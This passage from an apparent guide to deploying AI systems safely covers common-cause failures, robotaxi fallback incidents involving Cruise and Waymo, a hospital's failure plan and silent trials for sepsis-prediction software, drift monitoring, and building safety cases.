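Suppose a main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 demands, and its guard misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the two fail independently, they fail together once in 10 million demands (10,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that in a tenth of the main system's failures, whatever caused the failure also blinds the guard. Engineers call this a common cause. If *p* is the main system's failure rate, *c* the share of failures with a common cause and *g* the guard's miss rate in the other cases, then the combined failure rate is:

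*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*]

With these figures it is about one in 100,000, a hundred times worse than the first answer. Buying a better guard hardly helps:

| Share of failures that also blind the guard | Guard otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | Guard otherwise misses 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

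If a tenth of failures have a cause that also disables the guard, making the guard a thousand times better improves the result by about 1%. Reducing that share to one in a hundred improves it ninefold. A supplier who multiplies two small failure probabilities should therefore have to explain why the two parts would not fail at the same time. For example, if the hospital's simple rule took its readings from the same electronic record as the software, one broken link could disable both.

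The best-known evidence against assuming independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested the idea that several teams could write the same program separately and let the majority decide each answer. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide whether radar signals showed a missile that should be intercepted. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that they had checked very thoroughly.

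Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 130 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings rather than slips. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out the second case. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some parts of a problem are probably harder, and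 people get them wrong in similar ways.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small programming problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The burden of proof lies with whoever claims that versions fail independently, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that claim at the very low failure rates that critical systems need.

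Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that AI can write extra versions cheaply. If one AI model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same errors, so ten versions might be little more reliable than one.

Two versions of a program can still help detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs' outputs differed. The system didn't have to determine which program was right, because it had a safe state to fall back on.

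### When the safe state is not safe

A safe state is a condition in which a failing system poses an acceptably low risk. A train can reach one by stopping, but aircraft have to keep flying and hospitals have to keep treating patients. The self-driving car industry calls its safe state a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that the official definition requires only a stable stop, so the risk need not be minimal.

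On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped when it detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for 100 feet.

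The taxi pulled over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software had lost track of the pedestrian just before the taxi hit her, and it didn't recognise her legs although they were in a camera's view throughout. The fallback relied on the same perception that had just failed, so this was a common-cause failure. A technical investigation commissioned by Cruise found no fault in the hardware or software, which suggests that the taxi behaved as designed. The investigation also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

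Koopman suggests that public anger about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for a person to look, even if this holds up traffic.

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood waiting in the road. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections.

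*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo's 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another got in the way of firefighters arriving at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

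Asking a person for help is a sensible fallback when cars run into problems one at a time, but the blackout caused the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Even if all 70 were working at once, each would cover about 43 cars, so they could keep up only if the average car needed less than about a minute and a half of help per hour.

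Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but that did not clear the streets either. The city received the most reports of problems between six and eight. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the same hotline five times during another emergency and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, reports that at a hearing in March the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow. This seems reasonable, since a fallback that works for 50 cars may fail for 800.

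### People as the backup

Many plans end with a person taking over. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend to either ignore it or trust it completely, and may misunderstand what it is doing. Trained professionals also make mistakes when they take charge in a hurry. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. Several instruments correctly showed which engine was damaged. But in the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, smoke in the cabin would have pointed to the right engine, so they shut that one down. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

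Uber's distracted operator and the Boeing test pilot who needed ten seconds to react fit the same pattern. But nearly all of this evidence comes from investigations of disasters, and nobody investigates a flight on which the pilot took over and landed safely, so the evidence shows how takeovers go wrong but not how often. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the Cruise taxi could have prevented the dragging and might even have avoided the first impact.

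A system that relies on people to step in has to stay safe on its own for as long as they need to notice a problem, understand it and act. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the collision, but by then it was already pulling over. The delivery cart can stay safe by standing still. Sepsis usually develops over hours, so nurses have time to take over from the alert software, provided somebody tells them it has stopped working.

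### The hospital's plan on one page

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise organisations to decide in advance when they will go back to a system without AI, and to update their emergency procedures to cover bypassing or replacing the AI. They refer readers to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, for broader risk assessment. Their guidance is for industrial plants, but a hospital can follow the same advice.

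The hospital first needs a reliable sign that the software has stopped working. A long period without alerts is a poor one. If the ten or so alerts a day arrive at random, a gap of more than 12 hours will occur by chance about 21 times a year, and staff will soon ignore a warning triggered by it. A gap of more than 24 hours will occur by chance only about once in eight years, but in a day without the software the hospital would lose its help with two or three sepsis patients.

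A better method is to test the software every hour with an invented patient who has obvious sepsis, and to send the resulting alert to the IT department instead of a ward. If no alert arrives, something is broken. The IT department should also compare the number of checks in the log with the number of patients, because an overloaded server might check the invented patient and skip real ones.

The plan could then look like this. The times are only examples, and the hospital's doctors and nurses would need to set their own.

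| Part of the plan | What it says |
|---|---|
| Triggers | The invented patient produces no alert within 10 minutes; the software skips real patients two hours in a row; laboratory results stop arriving for an hour; an alert names the wrong patient; or the senior nurse on duty thinks the alerts are unsafe |
| Immediate action | IT turns the alerts off, puts "SEPSIS ALERTS OFF" on every ward screen and phones each ward |
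| Owner | The senior nurse on duty can stop the software without asking anyone. The medical director takes charge within an hour |
| Manual procedure | Nurses measure every patient's pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure every four hours, and hourly for those at highest risk. They record the results on paper and call a doctor if the simple rule says so |
| Patients already at risk | A doctor reviews everyone the software should have checked since the last successful test |
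| Time limits | All wards are using paper within 30 minutes. Extra nurses arrive within four hours. After 24 hours, the medical director decides whether to postpone planned admissions |
| Notice to patients | A doctor tells any patient whose treatment was late what happened, through an interpreter if necessary, and explains how to complain |
| Records | IT saves the logs, the software version and the settings before anyone changes them |
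| Restart | The hospital knows the cause, the repaired version passes tests on records the vendor has not seen, and the medical director signs |

The plan makes the software easier to stop than to restart, because a nurse who had to wake a director at three in the morning to stop it might decide to wait. But the hospital loses whatever benefit the software brings while it is stopped, so the medical director should count how often each trigger is a false alarm.

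The time limits are there because manual procedures also become less reliable the longer they are used. Nurses can manage hourly checks for one night, but after three days they will be tired and behind on other work.

Organisations that feel under attack can easily mishandle giving notice of a failure. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators and journalists, yet Cruise left it out of its first written report to the federal safety regulator. Cruise says an outside review did not establish that its staff meant to mislead anyone. But Koopman argues that the company had to shut down its service more because of this failure to disclose than because of the crash.

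### Practising the plan

Cruise also had a written plan, but staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". The remote workers saw the collision within seconds, but the response team labelled it minor, and more than six hours passed before managers received a clear message that the taxi had dragged someone. Nobody at Cruise called an ambulance, although a bystander did. Koopman found no mention that staff had practised for such an event.

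The hospital could start with a tabletop exercise, in which the people named in the plan talk through a failure. This is cheap and quickly exposes out-of-date phone numbers. The hospital also needs to actually turn the alerts off, because a tabletop exercise doesn't show whether a night nurse can find the paper charts.

If each ward worked one eight-hour shift a month without the software, those shifts would make up about 1% of the year and affect about ten of the 960 patients the software normally catches. To protect them, the hospital could still send the alerts to a senior nurse, who would step in if the ward hadn't noticed the patient within a set time. The hospital could then see how long switching to paper takes and how many measurements nurses miss.

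These shifts might also help staff keep their skills. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but they give no figures for how fast this happens. The shifts would be a poor way to measure this loss, because they would include only about 13 new sepsis patients a year, too few to distinguish a moderate decline from bad luck. The hospital could instead test nurses each year on written cases from old records and compare their scores over time.

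### Undoing decisions about people

Software in a benefits office may decide who gets money or whom to investigate for fraud. No sensor can detect that the software has wrongly accused a family, and the family will often be the first to know. Appeals are therefore a way to detect failures as well as recover from them.

The office can add automatic checks. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a paired test that reruns every case with the person's race or gender changed, though they consider this fairly weak protection. If the result changes, the case can go to a member of staff before anyone acts on it.

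Benefits offices also have something like a safe state, which is to keep paying until the appeal is over. Some of that money will go to people who weren't entitled to it, and the office may never get it back. But a family that loses its home because payments were wrongly stopped can't easily recover either, and is usually less able to bear the loss.

The person who hears the appeal should look at the evidence before seeing the software's conclusion, because otherwise they may just agree with it. They also need the power to reverse the decision and repay the money. If they find that the software caused the mistake, the office should search for everyone else affected by the same fault, including people who never appealed, since some of them may not have understood the letter.

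An appeals process can also be overwhelmed by too many cases at once, as Waymo's remote help was. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more than 26,000 families. If each case took two hours to review, the work would take 52,000 hours, or about 30 people working full-time for a year. An office that normally gets a few appeals a week will not have 30 spare reviewers, so its plan should include a way to suspend a whole group of decisions while it finds more reviewers.

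## Trying the system on site and watching it in use

The hospital has tested its sepsis software on old records and has a plan for when it fails. Suppose the vendor has since retrained the software on more patients who need interpreters, and now claims it detects sepsis equally well in everyone. The hospital can check that claim properly only by running the new version on its own wards.

### A sepsis model that hospitals installed before checking

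The Epic Sepsis Model, an earlier example of a tool that missed most cases, shows why local checks matter. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then checked it at the University of Michigan's hospital. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the scores the model produced every 15 minutes with which patients went on to develop sepsis.

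The area under the curve, or AUC, measures accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model achieved 0.63 at Michigan.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of them, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already promptly treated many of those it did flag, so it identified only 183 patients (7% of those with sepsis) who had not received antibiotics in time. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that if staff had examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have done 109 examinations for each case of sepsis that developed in the next four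 hours.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A buyer comparing two accuracy figures should first check that both are based on the same definition of the condition.

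Other hospitals have had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results for the same model from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. They also found that another Epic model, which predicts when a patient's condition will deteriorate, averaged 0.79 in outside studies, almost exactly what Epic had reported. So a hospital has to measure a model's performance on site rather than subtract a fixed amount from the vendor's figure.

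### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the software works on live cases but the people treating the patients never see its output. The hospital could run one like this:

1. *Freeze the product.* The version, the alert threshold and any rule for muting repeated alerts stay the same until the trial ends.
2. *Set the pass mark.* Before anyone sees a result, the hospital writes down how it will decide who had sepsis, and which results would rule the software out.
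3. *Run it on live records.* The software scores every patient each hour from whatever data have arrived by then. The scores go into a file that ward staff cannot open.
4. *Find out who had sepsis.* Doctors who have not seen the scores review the charts, including a random sample from patients whom nobody treated for sepsis.
5. *Compare.* The hospital calculates the results overall and for its main groups of patients, and counts how often the software produced no score at all.

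The hospital also needs to decide what to do if someone running the trial notices a very high score for a patient nobody is treating for sepsis. Acting on every score would spoil the comparison, and the scores are unproven. But a doctor who sees clear signs of untreated sepsis has a duty to that patient. A doctor outside the trial could check the highest scores every few hours, warn the ward if a patient is plainly in danger, and record each warning so that the analysis can account for it.

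A silent trial can expose faults that no test on old data would find. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes software that a Toronto children's hospital developed to predict from ultrasound images whether an infant with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The software achieved an AUC of 0.90 on images set aside from the original collection. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, its AUC fell to 0.50 because it predicted surgery for every one.

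The new patients were younger, and a different share of the affected kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

The team had found this repair using the trial's own patients, so they could not use the same patients to show that it worked. They therefore retrained the software and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where it achieved 0.91. It caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but still wrongly flagged 46% of those that didn't. The researchers also found that the software took less than a minute to use, and they asked families how they felt about AI in their child's care.

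Few silent trials are this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) found 75 published examples and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the software's output against what was actually wrong with the patients on site. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the shortage of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap. Vendors can mean many different things by a "successful" silent trial, so a buyer should ask who decided the right answers and whether they had already seen the software's output.

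### What trials of the newer Epic model found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied it in live use over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 were using the new one.

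The four systems also got quite different results from the same product. To catch 60% of cases, one needed an alert threshold of 14 and another 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss far more patients than it expected, or overload its nurses with alerts. Even with the right thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The 60% detection rate is also on the high side. Epic considers the scores unreliable in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce detection from 60% to about 42%.

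Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, covering 198,494 visits. They checked the model's scores against each of three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition Epic used to train the model, a threshold that caught 82% of cases also flagged 21% of all visits, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, the AUC under that definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that the model did better once doctors already suspected sepsis.

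The way researchers count alerts can matter even more than the definition. Most studies give each patient one result, based on that patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system near Boston, where the model was running silently, and found an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUC was 0.62. The hourly method gave about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the usual method.

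Nurses deal with alerts as they arrive, so the second method is closer to their experience. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because patients who developed sepsis had often triggered a false alert earlier, so the useful one was muted. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which might have improved all these figures. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts should run its silent trial with muting on.

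### Widening use in stages

In a silent trial, no nurse sees an alert, so the trial can't show whether nurses will respond to alerts, ignore them or stop checking patients who have none. Nor can it show whether patients benefit. The hospital can learn these things by widening use gradually:

| Stage | Who sees the alerts | What the hospital learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, three months | Nobody on the wards | How accurate the software is here | It meets the pass mark |
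| First use, two months | Nurses on two wards | How they respond, and how much work it causes | They examine flagged patients within 30 minutes and keep up their routine checks |
| Comparison, six months | Half the wards, chosen by lot | Whether patients get treatment sooner | Treatment is sooner, without a rise in harm from unneeded antibiotics |
| General use | All wards | Rare failures and gradual changes | The hospital keeps watching |

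This is a shortened version of a common pattern. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, recommends six stages for software that helps choose heart drugs, with a randomised trial before general use.

Choosing the wards by lot matters because comparing the hospital before and after the software arrives can easily mislead. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. They point out that staff on the lookout for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. In the sepsis hospital's six-month comparison, each half would have about 300 sepsis patients, enough to compare how soon doctors treat them but probably too few to detect a modest difference in deaths.

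Success at one stage may not carry over to the next. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If the hospital starts on ordinary wards, it should treat intensive care as a new operating domain with its own silent trial. A larger deployment can also cause problems by itself, as Waymo found when hundreds of its cars sent requests for help during the San Francisco blackout. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give a similar warning in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* about regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products on a small scale under relaxed rules.

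Going slowly can also harm patients, because if the alerts save lives, those on the wards without them miss out for six months. The hospital should therefore set the dates for each stage in advance, so that no stage drags on through neglect.

### Choosing what to watch

Once the software is in use, the hospital could collect hundreds of statistics about it. The most useful ones show whether the assumptions behind the decision to use it are still true. The limits below are only examples.

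| Assumption | Indicator | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| The software catches 80% of sepsis cases | Share of confirmed cases with an alert before treatment | Below 68% in any month |
| It works as well for patients who need an interpreter | The same share for this group, over the past year | More than three points behind other patients |
| Laboratory results reach it in time | Share of results in the record within an hour | Below 95% on any day |
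| Nurses respond to alerts | Time from alert to examination | More than 30 minutes for a typical patient |
| Nurses still check patients without alerts | Share of routine checks done on time | Any lasting fall from the level before the software |
| This is the version the hospital tested | Version number in the log | Any change |

The fifth row may be the most valuable. The hospital's original list of hazards included nurses taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, but nobody knew how often that happened. Late or missing routine checks would reveal it weeks or months before a patient died. The second row will give false alarms because the group has only about 120 sepsis patients a year, so the response should be something that takes little effort, such as asking a doctor to review the missed cases.

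Each indicator needs an owner who will act on it, and the hospital will have to work out many of the details alone. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many papers recommending that organisations assign owners and plan for retiring software, but little direct evidence of how they monitor, change or retire it in practice.

### Detecting drift

Software can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it, because the conditions it is used in can change. Engineers call this drift. The hospital might start admitting older patients, the laboratory might buy a new analyser, or doctors might order blood tests earlier than they used to.

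Counting alerts is the easiest way to look for drift, but it can miss the most dangerous kind, in which the software catches a smaller share of sepsis cases. The software flags about 73 patients a week, and chance alone will rarely take that number below 47 or above 98, so a number outside this range deserves investigation. But if the share of sepsis cases it catches fell from 80% to 60%, the weekly number of alerts would fall only from about 73 to 68, because most alerts are false alarms, and nobody would notice the change.

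The hospital therefore has to keep finding out who had sepsis. With about 100 cases a month, a fall from 80% to 60% would usually show up within a month, while a fall to 75% might take half a year to detect. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's accuracy every week and found no drift, but their trial lasted less than six months.

Live alerts also interfere with the measurement. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics just in case. Many definitions use those orders to identify sepsis, so the alert can appear correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at their four sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. The hospital can limit the problem by having doctors review a sample of charts with the alerts hidden.

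The four sites also kept the old model running silently after they switched to the new one, and other hospitals could do the same. If both versions get worse in the same month, the patients or the data have probably changed, but if only the new one does, the hospital should suspect the software. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, likewise recommends running models silently to detect drift without influencing care.

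### Keeping a record for investigators

Some roboticists want robots and AI systems to carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would record what the system sensed, decided and did, so that investigators could work out what happened in accidents and in incidents where someone was wronged but not injured.

Under its contract, the hospital already gets a log of every input, score, alert and version. An investigator would also need to know what the staff saw and did. If a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, the record should show whether the software checked her, which results it had at the time, what score it gave and when a nurse last examined her. With these details, an investigator could distinguish a missing blood result from a bad prediction or a skipped round.

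The hospital should store a copy of the record where neither the vendor nor the ward can alter it, and keep all the clocks synchronised. It should also decide who may read the record and for what purpose. Nurses who expect managers to use it against them may start recording what looks good rather than what happened.

### Waymo and the school buses

Recorders that belong to someone else can be just as important. Austin's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally, and these recorded violations by Waymo's driverless taxis. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on people happening to see a violation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Austin's higher count may be due more to its cameras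 than to how the taxis drove there.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and anyone riding in or walking near a Waymo would assume that it obeys this law. In one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating in October 2025.

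Waymo then assumed that it could repair the fault with new software. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that, according to the Austin school district, five incidents happened in November 2025 after an earlier update. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing its fix on 17 November, and it filed a formal recall in December. But on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on NHTSA's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025.

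This shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it doesn't show whether they became rarer. NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, and the period after the fix may have been much longer than the period before it. If there were 10 incidents in three months of term before the fix and 11 in eight months of term after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many of those they passed. The query is a request for this kind of information, not a finding that the fix failed, though it could lead to another recall.

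The remaining assumption was about people. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

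In this incident the car initially did the right thing, but its human assistant then gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why. The wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, which is far worse than the minute an empty car would have spent waiting after a wrong "yes". Waymo could allow for this difference by requiring a second person to agree before a car drives past anything that might be a school bus.

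In Waymo's favor, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that the company's recall filing reported no collisions. A Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but she had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and no school bus was involved. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it touched her. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can break the law without being cited.

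Human drivers also break this law often. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. According to Koopman, Waymo says its cars were better than human drivers even before the repairs. He roughly estimates that the cars passed school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as people do, but he does not show the calculation.

### When to stop, and how to show that a repair is real

Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic laws. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. He wants states to consider a points system like the one for human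 drivers, under which repeated violations would automatically take the cars off some or all roads.

One reader of Koopman's article objected that a system that saves many lives overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. This is a good argument against banning Waymo from Austin, but a weaker one against keeping its cars away from schools for a few hours a day, since nearly all the benefit would remain. The drawback of such a pause is that a few passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

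Waymo has accepted limits of this kind elsewhere. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because some had driven past ramp-closure signs in Arizona and California, and it temporarily restricted where they could drive, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

A company can make these decisions faster if it sets the rule in advance. The hospital might decide that if the software repeats a potentially fatal error that the vendor claimed to have fixed, staff will turn off its alerts on the affected wards until someone has explained why the error happened again. The hospital's simple rule based on nurses' own measurements would still protect the patients there.

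Koopman also asks how anyone can trust a company's next claim that it has fixed a fault. He argues that the origin of the school-bus fault matters. If the fault was there all along, Waymo either missed it or noticed it and did not fix it. If it was new in autumn 2025, an update introduced it, and the millions of miles driven by earlier versions were poor evidence about the cars then on the road. A convincing claim that a fault is fixed therefore starts with an explanation of what went wrong and when it began.

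The next step is to test the repair on situations the developers did not use to design it, as the Toronto team did with its second group of infants. The number of situations matters as much as the result. If a company's fleet had been passing one stopped bus in 100, the company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show that the new software was at least ten times better. It can collect some of these in simulation, but it also needs real buses, because simulated ones may lack whatever caused the violations.

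The hospital can check its vendor's repair more efficiently by running the old and new versions silently on the same patients. In three months it will see only about 30 sepsis patients who need an interpreter. If the old version catches 18 of them and the new one catches the same 18 and six more, luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the two versions were equally good, all six differences would favor the same version only about once in 32 trials. The hospital should also check that the new version hasn't become worse for everyone else, and keep the hazard on its list until a full year's results confirm the improvement.

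## Judging the evidence and deciding whether to use the system

After its trials, the hospital has a list of hazards, test results, a fallback plan and figures from its own wards. The medical director now has to decide whether these justify using the software throughout the hospital. The results alone can't settle that, because someone has to explain why they mean serious harm is unlikely there. Engineers write this explanation as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

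Britain adopted safety cases for its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) note in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety cases now often inform the approval of new systems in defence, aviation and healthcare. An assurance case has the same form but can cover other properties, such as fairness.

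### How a safety case is built

The writer starts with a top claim that names the system, its use and the limit on harm. This claim is too broad to check directly, so the writer splits it into smaller claims, and splits those again, until each can be supported by a piece of evidence. At every split, the writer explains why the larger claim would be true if all the smaller ones were. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree, using a notation from the University of York in which claims are "goals", the reasoning is a "strategy" and the evidence is a "solution".

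One small branch of the hospital's case might look like this:

1. *Claim.* If the software stops checking patients, staff will know within 70 minutes.
2. *Evidence.* The IT department secretly stopped the test copy 20 times, and the alarm sounded within 70 minutes every time.
3. *Reasoning.* Every hour the software receives an invented patient with obvious sepsis. If it has stopped, it cannot raise the expected alert, and the alarm sounds ten minutes later.
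4. *Doubt.* An overloaded server might check the invented patient and skip real ones.

The doubt is enough to reject the claim as written. The hospital's plan addresses it by comparing the number of checks in the log with the number of patients, but that comparison raises the alarm only after the problem has lasted two hours. The claim therefore has to change from 70 minutes to about two hours, and a doctor has to say whether that is soon enough. A written case is useful mainly because writing it makes people argue about such questions before a patient is harmed.

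### A case that includes fairness

Porter and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable as well as safe. They base it on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, doing no unjustified harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Transparency supports all four. They consider the use of a system acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object to it.

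Suppose the hospital's top claim is that *using this version on the adult wards for the next year, alongside nurses' usual checks, is ethically acceptable*. A short version of the case might be:

| Principle | Sub-claim | Main evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Patients with sepsis get treatment sooner | The six-month comparison between wards | Nurses may have worked faster because they knew about the trial |
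| No unjustified harm | No group of patients is worse off than before | Nurses kept up their routine checks, and the simple rule works without the software | Checks may slip once the trial is over |
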